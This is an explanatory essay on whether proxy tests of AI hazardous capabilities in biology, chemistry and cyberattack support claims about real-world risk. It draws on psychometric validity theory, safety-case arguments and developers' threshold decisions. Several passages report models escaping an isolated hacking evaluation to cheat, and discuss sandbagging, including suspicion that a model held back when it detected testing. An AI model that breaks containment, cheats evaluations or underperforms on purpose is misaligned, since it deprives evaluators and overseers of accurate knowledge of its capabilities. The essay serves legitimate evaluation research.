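# Do written and simulated tests measure what AI systems could do in the real world with hazardous capabilities?

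## The tests, their targets and the kinds of validity

A hazardous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could cause serious harm or help a person to cause it. The best-known evaluations concern biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer networks. Developers run them before releasing a new model, and some government institutes run their own. The results affect whether developers release a model and with which safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to a full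 assessment of large-scale risks, including model evaluations, before they put a model on the market.

Almost none of these tests include the dangerous act. Evaluators use a stand-in, called a "proxy task" in the research literature, which is a safe or cheap task whose result serves as evidence about a dangerous one that nobody carries out. The real-world ability they want to assess is the target capability. The problem of how far a result on the stand-in supports a claim about the target is older than AI, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from psychologists who worked on personality and ability tests in the 1950s.

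### Why evaluators use stand-ins, and which ones

The most obvious reason to test AI systems on substitute tasks is that the real ones are dangerous. If volunteers in a trial managed to make a pathogen, the result would be a disaster. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that ethical and security concerns of this kind force researchers to use substitutes. Many countries also restrict work with dangerous organisms and treat breaking into someone else's network as a crime. A written test costs little to rerun on the next model, whereas a laboratory study needs benches, supervisors and participants with weeks to spare. Time before release may be the tightest limit. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that large studies with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, while frontier models advance from week to week.

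Stand-ins vary widely in how closely they resemble the target. Suppose the worry is that an AI system would help a person with little training do laboratory work with a dangerous organism. A written question resembles that situation least. For example, evaluators might take a published laboratory protocol, insert an error and ask the model to find it. A self-contained digital task is somewhat closer. The model receives files and software and has to deliver a finished piece of work, such as an analysis of experimental readings. It has to get several steps right in sequence, but nothing outside the computer can go wrong.

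In a simulated environment, a program replaces the laboratory. The model, or a person using it, chooses an action, the program returns a result, and the next choice depends on that result. This adds feedback, but only the failures that the programmers thought to include can occur. In a test with a physical substitute, people work at a real bench with a harmless organism, on steps that resemble the dangerous ones. Reagents can spoil, people can make handling mistakes, and an experiment can fail for no visible reason. Biologists call work done wholly on a computer *in silico*, and work with physical biological materials wet-lab work. No evaluator can arrange the real setting, in which a person who intends harm would work with the dangerous organism in whatever room and with whatever equipment they could get.

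Even tests that use the same kind of stand-in can measure different things. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of recalling the capital of Laos unprompted, which is a different task from picking it from a list with London, Paris and Rome. Batalis, a biochemist, makes the same point about laboratory work. Spotting errors added to published protocols doesn't show that a model can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. The added errors are on the page, but the cause of a failed experiment may be in a bottle, an incubator or the user's technique, and the user may not mention the detail that would reveal it.

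### One score, three targets

People often use one score to support claims about what a model can do alone, how much it helps a given user, and how likely harm is, but one of these claims can easily be true when the others are false.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe how Google assessed the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk of its Gemini models by asking experts to judge whether the models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. This measures the model alone, because the experts judged the answers but did not try to act on them. The result therefore does not show how much further a user would get with the model's help.

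How much further a user gets is a matter of uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. To measure it, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system by itself, and people with the AI system. The AI-only condition is there because people who merely pass on the model's output would otherwise look like successful collaborators. They express uplift as a ratio:

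U = (performance of people with the AI system) ÷ (performance of people without it)

A ratio of 1 means the AI gives no help, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If unaided people cannot do the task at all, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny.

The ratio is easy to read, but it needs the raw success rates beside it. A rise from 1 success in 100 attempts to 5 gives U = 5, while a rise from 40 to 80 gives only U = 2, though it adds ten times as many successes. Small control groups can also distort the ratio. If 5 per cent of unaided novices would succeed, a group of ten will have no successes about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), making the estimated ratio infinite by chance.

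Uplift also doesn't necessarily match what the model can do alone. A model that knows the answer may provide little uplift if the user asks the wrong question or could have found the same information in a textbook. And a person stuck on one step may get past it with help from a model that can't finish the whole task.

Harm is even further removed from what the tests measure. The *Safety & Security Chapter* refers to the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Both depend on how many people would try, whether they could get materials, how well the developer's safeguards hold and how fast anyone would notice. A test of the model supplies one input to an estimate of risk. The others have to come from other sources, such as intelligence work or the study of past attacks.

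### Validity belongs to a claim

The question "is this a valid test?" therefore has no single answer. A set of virology questions might be a good measure of what a model can recall but a poor guide to what a novice could do with it. Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, based his account on this point in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He held that validity belongs to the meaning given to a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. The idea was already present in Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." That paper grew out of an American Psychological Association committee that had to decide what investigators should establish before a test was published.

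Batalis reaches much the same position by drawing on laboratory work. She asks of any evaluation what it actually measured and which claims that supports. Her example is a standard method for showing how much of a protein a sample contains. If treated cells contain less of the protein than untreated ones, the treatment may be suppressing production, or the cells may be breaking the protein down faster. Even an accurate measurement of the amount cannot by itself show which explanation is right. Similarly, a rising score on a biology test shows that the answers have improved, but greater knowledge of biology is only one possible explanation.

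A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what a test measured. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score gives much more support to the claim that it can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook than to the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. They add that a test which fails to support a broad claim may still support a modest one, so it need not be discarded. Similarly, a virology test score supports claims about other written virology questions better than claims that the model could help a novice with laboratory work, and it gives even less support to claims about the likelihood of an attack.

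### Criterion validity and construct validity

Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores predict a separately measured real outcome. Cronbach and Meehl describe the standard procedure, in which researchers give the test, measure the outcome independently in the same subjects, and compute the correlation. They call the validity predictive if the outcome is measured later and concurrent if it is measured at about the same time as the test. The test's content may be of no interest in itself. In their example, an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks may still use a block test because its score may predict something the employer does care about.

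For hazardous capabilities, evaluators could give several models a written troubleshooting test and then have novices work with each model at the bench on a harmless organism. If novices succeed more often with the models that scored higher, the written test has some criterion validity for that outcome. But bench work with a harmless organism is also a stand-in for real misuse. Cronbach and Meehl described the same difficulty in psychology, where the criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test, and a researcher could keep checking each criterion against a more ultimate one without end. With biological weapons, the ultimate criterion would be a record of real attempts, with and without AI help, which everyone hopes will never be large enough to analyse.

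Construct validity is the degree to which a test result supports the claim that the test measured a particular ability. A construct is an attribute, such as skill at troubleshooting experiments, that nobody can observe directly but that testers suppose underlies performance. Because researchers can't compare scores with a direct measurement of the construct, they check whether other things are true that should be true if the test measures it. Cronbach and Meehl call this web of expected relations a nomological network.

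In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing that he has failed an exam. That correlation shows how well the test predicts sweating, without further interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations become relevant, such as that it measures academic ambition. A correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale would support the anxiety explanation, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims would count against ambition. Researchers could check a troubleshooting test for AI models in similar ways. If the test measures troubleshooting skill, people with years of laboratory experience should outscore people who have only read the textbooks, models should rank in the same order when the answer options are removed, and skill at multiple-choice exams in unrelated subjects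 should explain little of the scores.

The outcome of such work is a matter of degree. Cronbach and Meehl give a rough calculation for a test of creativity, which they define as independent of knowledge. If the scores correlate at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16 per cent of their reliable variation (0.40 squared) does not reflect creativity. If they also correlate at 0.60 with creative problem-solving in a laboratory, at least 36 per cent tentatively does. The share that reflects creativity is therefore between 36 and 84 per cent, a wide range but more informative than calling the test valid.

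### Under-representation and irrelevant variance

Messick names two ways a test can miss its construct, and he thinks both occur in every assessment. One is construct under-representation, which means that the test leaves out something the target capability requires. A written test of laboratory skill leaves out tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually gain by doing and find hard to put into words. A hacking exercise that gives the model one vulnerable program leaves out the work of finding that program among thousands of machines. Omissions like these tend to make a model look more capable than it is, but omissions can also make it look less capable. Messick observes that people may score low because the assessment lacks something that would have let them display their competence, and the same can happen to a model tested without the search tools a real user would give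 it. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or training.

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the target capability. Messick divides it into irrelevant easiness and irrelevant difficulty. Irrelevant easiness comes from stray clues in the format or from material the test-taker has met before. It raises a model's score when the correct option is always the longest, or when the questions appeared in its training data. Irrelevant difficulty comes from extraneous demands, as when a poor reader does badly on a test of subject knowledge or a model loses marks because its answers are in the wrong file format.

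Whether an influence on a test score is irrelevant depends on the claim being made. Reading difficulty, as with Messick's poor reader, contaminates a score meant to measure subject knowledge, but it belongs in a score meant to predict performance in a job that also involves reading. Similarly, an AI model that declines to answer questions about pathogens will score low on a virology test. The refusals are noise if the claim is about what the model is able to do, because they hide its ability. But the evaluator should measure them if the claim is about how much the public version would help a user who makes no effort to get round its safeguards.

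More realistic tests have these problems too. Messick warns that "authentic" simulations of real tasks are full of contextual clues, and people may respond to ones that have no bearing on the ability being tested. A simulated company network in which every file is relevant to the task is easier to search than a real one, where most files are junk. Realistic tasks also take longer, which leaves time for fewer of them. A bench study might cover a handful of procedures in depth, while a written test samples hundreds of topics thinly. Tests can therefore be ordered from written questions to real settings by how closely they resemble the real world, but that order should not be read as a ranking of their evidence.

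### External validity, and what "ecological" first meant

External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for people, tasks and situations other than those studied. It overlaps with construct validity, but *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) offers a useful distinction. External validity concerns whether an effect carries over to new conditions when the causal question stays the same, while construct validity concerns whether replacing the treatment or the outcome with a proxy changes that question. In a trial, for example, biology students with an AI system might outperform students without one at growing a harmless organism. Whether the system would help middle-aged engineers just as much with the same organism is a question of external validity. Whether growing the harmless organism can represent work with a dangerous one is a question of construct validity.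 Testing a larger and more varied group of participants would help answer the first question but not the second.

Ecological validity, in current usage, is the degree to which test conditions resemble those in which people would use the ability. A cyber range, a purpose-built computer network on which attackers can practise without touching real systems, has low ecological validity if nobody defends it but the target organisation would have a security team on duty. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term with a different meaning, the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object it indicates, such as the image on the retina and the thing that casts it. An animal cannot inspect the object directly, so it relies on cues that are not always right, and ecological validity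 measured how often a cue was right.

An evaluator with a test score is in a similar position to Brunswik's animal. A written quiz that looked nothing like a laboratory would have high ecological validity in Brunswik's sense if its scores closely tracked success in the laboratory, but almost none in the current sense. Critics who call a stand-in test unrealistic often switch between the two meanings.

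Holleman and colleagues object to the current usage because hardly anyone who uses the term says which features of the "real world" are missing. They cite a late nineteenth-century dispute over Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats in puzzle boxes. A critic, Mills, complained that cats in small enclosures could not behave naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without naming anything concretely unfit about them. Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike and ask researchers to specify the context they care about instead of appealing to realism in general.

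Brunswik's remedy was what he called representative design, in which researchers sample situations as well as people. According to *Keep it real*, an article on experimental control in cognitive neuroscience, he accused psychologists of a double standard because they sampled people carefully to generalise to a population, but picked their tasks by hand. To apply his remedy to a cyber range, evaluators would first state which networks the claim covers, such as those of regional hospitals. They would then find out how many of these networks run outdated software, how many have someone watching at night and how often the two go together, and build the test networks in those proportions. This would let them say which hospitals a successful intrusion on the range represents, instead of relying on the builders' impression that the range is realistic.

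## What passing or failing a stand-in can prove

Evaluators argue from a failed stand-in that a model lacks a dangerous capability (ruling out), or from a passed one that the model has it (ruling in). A failure rules the capability out only if the stand-in is necessary for the dangerous task, meaning that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the stand-in. A pass rules the capability in only if the stand-in is sufficient or close to it, meaning that nearly any model able to do the stand-in could also do the dangerous task.

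Cooking from a recipe shows how easily one of these conditions can hold without the other. Someone who can't read the recipe will probably fail to cook the dish, but plenty of people who can read it still burn the dinner. A reading test is therefore a fair way to identify people who will fail, but it is much less useful for finding those who will succeed. Even failing the test is weak evidence if a friend might read the recipe aloud.

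### The premises behind ruling out

In nuclear energy, aviation and some other industries, engineers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer can make into four kinds: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that restrictions would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The main evidence for the first kind is that the model fails stand-in tests.

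*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the inability argument for cyberattacks. It breaks the claim that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the AI lets a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The stand-ins are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. If the AI doesn't raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level on these challenges, the developer concludes that this risk model is of no concern.

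Written out in full, an argument of this kind has five premises:

1. The evaluators have found the routes by which the model could cause the harm or help someone cause it.
2. Every route requires the ability that the stand-in measures.
3. The testers got the model's best performance out of it.
4. The model failed.
5. Neither the model nor the tools around it will improve enough to change the result while the model is in use.

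The test supplies only the fourth. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers publish and defend the rest, because without them a model's failure on a test doesn't support a claim that it is safe.

### Is the stand-in really necessary?

Goemans and colleagues describe proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the high-level capability. But they consider a proxy task adequate only if failing it implies that the risk model is of no concern, which correlation cannot guarantee. Scores on hacking challenges might correlate with success against real networks across many models, yet one model with an unusual mix of skills could fail the challenges and still break into a network.

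A model that fails a stand-in can also still contribute to harm when people use it, because it may help someone who is stuck on one step of a task it can't finish. Goemans and colleagues partly address this by naming the attacker in each risk model and recommending tests in which people work with the AI. The same failure can then be reassuring when the attacker is a novice who needs help with every step, but almost irrelevant when it is a criminal group that needs help with only one.

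It is more plausible that a task is necessary for a hazardous capability when the task is very basic. For example, it is hard to see how a model that cannot write a working program could write new malicious software. But strong models pass basic tasks, so these tests cannot show that they lack the capability. Models still fail some harder tasks, but it is easier to imagine a way around those. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure to release a system could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which it does badly.

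### Routes that nobody thought of

When the risk is misuse by people, evaluators have to find every route an attacker would find. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle with enough expert help, though hard if the attacker might be a state. They are more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own. Such a system might exploit a weakness in a way no human would, without being competent at the tasks humans chose as stand-ins.

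As an example of a test for the danger that an AI system might keep itself running on the internet and accumulate money, Clymer and colleagues suggest checking whether it can use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework. A person trying to earn money online might well start there, but a program that could take over badly protected servers would have no use for the account. Failing this test would therefore be weak evidence that the system doesn't pose the danger.

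The objection is weaker against stand-ins that measure something every route has to include. To get into a computer network by any route, a system has to make some machine there do something its owner did not intend. But testers can't be sure that every route includes a given step, because there may be routes nobody has seen. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing how well the system plans, because a poor planner is unlikely to invent a strategy that its testers missed. This helps only with systems that plan poorly.

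An incident at OpenAI partly supports the objection. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The test's designers had not meant to leave that route open. But the steps the models took, such as exploiting an unknown flaw and gaining higher privileges, are also used by human intruders, and a model that failed ordinary hacking tests would probably not have managed them. The incident shows that evaluators can overlook a route, but not that a model can succeed without the skills they test.

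Goemans and colleagues accept that testing can't cover attacks unlike any seen before. To handle such attacks, they rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that this could fail if the harm comes faster than the response, or if the developer has let others download the model, because nobody can then recall it.

### Did the testers get the model's best performance?

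A capable model can fail a test because the testers used it badly, so a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On a test suite called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of a class of memory flaws. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model different scaffolding, the software and tools that surround a model and let it act. With the new scaffolding, the model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

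Refusals can hide ability too. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports on GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released in October 2026 to organisations it approves. It has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of the questions and answered 78.3 per cent correctly, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent and answered 63.3 per cent correctly. OpenAI also computes a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0 per cent on this measure, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability, its second-highest risk level.

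Counting refusals as correct answers makes sense when evaluators are trying to rule a capability out, because it assumes the model could have answered every question it declined. The resulting score is poor evidence that the model has the capability, since it would surely have got some of those questions wrong. Here, counting refusals as correct moved the score across the threshold.

Testers can avoid the guesswork if the developer gives them a model that doesn't refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several versions of that model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart think this kind of privileged access can justify ruling out misuse, because evaluators only have to do better than potential attackers. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes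 them. Some attackers also have advantages of their own. For example, Goemans and colleagues point out that a state might train the model further on a private collection of software flaws that the evaluators have never seen.

When a system acts alone, there is no human attacker to set the standard, so evaluators would have to find the limit of what the system can do. The system might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as a check, in which evaluators briefly train the model on examples of people doing the task and see whether its performance jumps. They add that this can fail if there are too few examples, or if the model would succeed by a method the examples don't show.

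Suspicion of sandbagging already affects how people interpret test results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He thinks the best explanation is that the model detected it was being tested and held back. SecureBio found mixed changes and no clear improvement. Tests of different skills can disagree even when a model isn't holding back, so the scores alone can't show whether it did.

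### How long a failure stays true

A test result describes the model on the day of the test, but users may later build better scaffolding, and anyone who can download a model can train it further. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask developers to show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even the easy versions is further from being able to do the real task than one that fails only the hardest. They give GPT-2, a weak predecessor of today's models, as an example of a model with a comfortable margin. They rate the inability argument, that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, as potentially strong but applicable only to fairly weak systems, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those capabilities.

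Developers sometimes extend the argument to future models. They test for a precursor, a lesser ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and treat its absence as grounds to keep training. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can show that the precursor must come first, or that it will appear early enough for the next round of tests to catch it. If a single improvement in training produces both abilities at once, testing for the precursor gives no advance warning.

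### What a pass proves

Passing a test sets what Barnett and Thiergart call a lower bound, because it shows that the model can do at least that task under those conditions. Clymer and colleagues go further and write that developers can easily provide evidence of a dangerous capability by showing that a model succeeds at an array of proxy tasks. That holds only if success at the tasks is close to sufficient for having the capability. One of their examples, a proxy task for bioweapons, is scoring above 50 per cent on a set of relevant questions. A model could do that and still be unable to help anyone make a bioweapon. If a task is chosen because any dangerous model would pass it, harmless models will often be able to pass it too.

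CSIS uses the image of ladders and gates to describe what is missing. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it: expertise, money, materials, premises and staff. AI can add rungs to the ladder. A model that explains how to enrich uranium adds one, but it doesn't supply the centrifuges. With help from a model that passes the same test, a state programme is therefore much closer to its gate than a person working alone, and the test score can't measure that difference.

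It is easier to show that a model has a dangerous capability when the test can include the real object. OpenAI defines Critical, its highest risk level for cyber capability, as the ability either to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level.

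Tests of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, produced the kind of evidence that can support such a claim. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model ran code of its choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, it also found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. Finding an unknown flaw in real software is all or a large part of the capability being tested for, so this result requires little inference about what the model could do outside a test. Infobae also reports that no model succeeded against a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. Those failures count against the condition about complete attacks, but they don't overturn the classification,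 because a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions.

Many stand-ins test skills that are neither necessary nor sufficient for causing harm in the real world. EUREKA-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI, as quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), calls it "a useful proxy" for open-ended scientific creativity, which might lead to dangerous research that is hard to foresee. Someone copying a known weapon doesn't need that creativity, and a model that has it still lacks a laboratory. A result on such a test can be evidence that a model has or lacks a hazardous capability, but it can't prove either.

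### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For a passed test it is:

P(capable | pass) = P(pass | capable) × P(capable) ÷ P(pass)

The left side is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, given that it passed. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance before the test that a model has the capability. A capable model passes 95 per cent of the time, and an incapable one passes 40 per cent of the time. In a group of 1,000 such models, 100 are capable, of which 95 pass and 5 fail. The other 900 are incapable, of which 360 pass and 540 fail.

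Of the 545 models that fail, only 5 are capable, so a failure lowers the probability that a model is capable from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Of the 455 that pass, 95 are capable, so a pass raises it to 21 per cent. The test is good at ruling out capability but poor at confirming it. Nearly every capable model passes, but incapable models are more common and a large minority of them pass too.

The table keeps the starting probability at 10 per cent and changes the test.

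| Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Probability after a failure | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 0.9% | 21% |
| 95% | 90% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| 95% | 1% | 0.6% | 91% |

In the second row, the test has become so easy that 90 per cent of incapable models pass. A pass leaves the probability at 10.5 per cent, almost where it started. This happens as a test approaches saturation, when nearly all strong models get high scores. In the third row, poor elicitation or sandbagging makes capable models fail 40 per cent of the time, so a failure is no longer very reassuring. A pass comes close to proof only in the last row, where almost no incapable model passes.

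The starting probability also matters. If evaluators already think the chance is 50 per cent, because the previous model came close, a failure on the original test leaves it at 7.7 per cent instead of 0.9 per cent. The same failed test is therefore less reassuring with each stronger generation of models.

More tests help only if they don't share a weakness. Passing a second test like the first raises the probability that a model is capable from 21 to 39 per cent if incapable models pass the two tests for unrelated reasons. If they pass both because the same textbook answers both, the probability stays at 21 per cent.

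Nobody knows these pass rates, because there is usually no safe way to find out which models really have the capability. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, but they suggest that later work attach probabilities to the claims and carry them through the argument. The numbers would be rough, but people could at least use them to tell whether they disagree about the test or about how dangerous the model seemed beforehand.

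### Chains of steps and repeated attempts

Most attacks and laboratory projects involve many steps, and a stand-in may cover only one of them. High scores on individual steps can easily lead readers to overestimate how often the model would complete the whole project. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a five-step project 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power) and a 20-step project 12 per cent of the time.

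Average scores can be even more misleading. A model that always succeeds at four steps of a five-step project and always fails at the fifth averages 80 per cent but never completes the project. A person who can do the fifth step, though, might complete the project every time with the model's help on the other four.

Testing each step only once can cause the opposite error. If a step succeeds half the time, three independent tries give an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5³). A model will finish a project with five such steps 3 per cent of the time if it gets one try at each step, and 51 per cent of the time if it gets three. An evaluator who allowed only single attempts might conclude that the model can't do the job, when a user who allowed three tries at each step would succeed about half the time.

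Repeated attempts help more with some tasks than others. The attempts have to be independent, so trying again is useless if the model fails because it lacks a piece of knowledge. The user also has to notice the failure and be able to try again. A user can see within seconds that a program has crashed, but a failed experiment may use up weeks and scarce material without revealing which step went wrong. On a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the security team.

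Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a model that narrowly fails tests of every component skill might learn what it lacks during the task, from the material it is working with. Scores on separate steps can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a model would do on the whole task, and evaluators need to know about feedback, costs and available help to tell which.

### Deciding when the evidence is unclear

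A developer does not have to prove that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards. Suppose that releasing a capable model without safeguards would on average do 100 times as much damage as the safeguards cost, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. Then they are worth adopting whenever the probability that the model has the capability is above 1 per cent. In the original Bayes example, a failure lowers that probability to just under 1 per cent. A pass on the saturated test leaves it at 10.5 per cent, which is far from showing that the model is dangerous but well above the level that justifies safeguards.

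Developers' decisions have followed roughly this logic. Goemans and colleagues observed that in 2024 developers relied largely on the argument that their models were incapable of dangerous work. While models scored well below human experts on biology questions, a developer could argue that they lacked the necessary knowledge. By 2025, according to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute was reporting that frontier models had surpassed expert baselines on various biology and chemistry tests. These results removed the main evidence that models were incapable of the work, but did not show that they could do it. CSIS also notes that a laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed a multi-stage task.

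Firms responded by changing how they acted on inconclusive evidence. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would give significant help with biological weapons, so it released the model under a stricter tier of safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate software, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. A model meets the High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent met this threshold and was taking a precautionary approach. It then gave gpt-5-thinking, a model in the GPT-5 family, the same classification.

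Both companies were uncertain whether their models had the capability, though Anthropic said it had not ruled this out and OpenAI said it had not confirmed it. A "High" label given as a precaution reflects that uncertainty. It is not a finding that the model can help a novice build a weapon. It also doesn't distinguish a model with a 5 per cent chance of having the capability from one with a 90 per cent chance.

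Precaution also has drawbacks. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened its restrictions on cybersecurity requests for GPT-6.2. According to the report, the company admits that this hampers some legitimate research into software flaws and makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra, even for permitted security work.

For its strongest models, Anthropic now tries to rule out only the higher of its two thresholds. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of its policy, defines the lower, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It had reached the same verdict in June on a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, but said the CB-2 judgement was much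 less clear than for earlier models. gentic.news reports that Anthropic adopted protective measures for both thresholds anyway.

The evidence that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls below the CB-2 threshold comes largely from its failures with human testers. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence, found that Anthropic's conclusion rests mostly on the model's failure to give good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Whether those failures are enough to rule out CB-2 depends on how Anthropic defines it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to refer to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, which Anthropic calls a clarification, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

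The new wording makes it easier to rule a model out. A model without good judgement does not meet the definition, because it could not replace the specialists from start to finish. Under the old wording, a team with good judgement of its own might have needed the model only for a difficult calculation. The failures that MCNAIR describes are strong evidence against full replacement and weaker evidence against that kind of help.

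Anthropic also rules capabilities out by comparing models. In June 2026 it concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, because Sonnet 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) likewise concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Comparing models saves a great deal of testing, but it works only if the developer judged the stronger model correctly and the tests rank models in the same order as their dangerous capabilities. If developers are wrong about the strongest model, the mistake affects every model they clear by comparison with it.

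OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) presents tests for High and Critical biological capability separately, and OpenAI classified both GPT-6.2 models as High. According to thezvi, who quotes the card, OpenAI has already begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical threshold, its highest, and is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards.

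## Evidence from written benchmarks

Much of the evidence behind classifications like these comes from written questions. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined what eight developers had published about their biological tests. It found that benchmarks (question sets that a computer can grade) made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. As far as Ho and Berg could tell in June 2025, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released no information about whether they ran biological evaluations.

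Benchmarks were also the only tests that outsiders could interpret. A reader can at least look at sample questions and compare models from different companies. By contrast, in a trial with human participants, Anthropic set a warning threshold at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25 per cent, which put the threshold at 125 per cent, and the published account did not explain what scale would allow such a score.

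### What the three main tests ask

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests whether a model knows facts that would be useful to an attacker. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Specialists worked out how an AI model might help with an attack, then wrote questions that an attacker might face along the way. They could not publish the most dangerous questions, so the released ones cover knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it. Li and colleagues count whichever letter the model gives the highest probability (A, B, C or D) as its answer.

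WMDP was also meant to support research on unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses knowledge of a subject. Ho and Berg suspect this is why many of the questions read like a science quiz. Li and colleagues accept that WMDP is better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at showing that it has one, because a model that knows the facts may still be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon.

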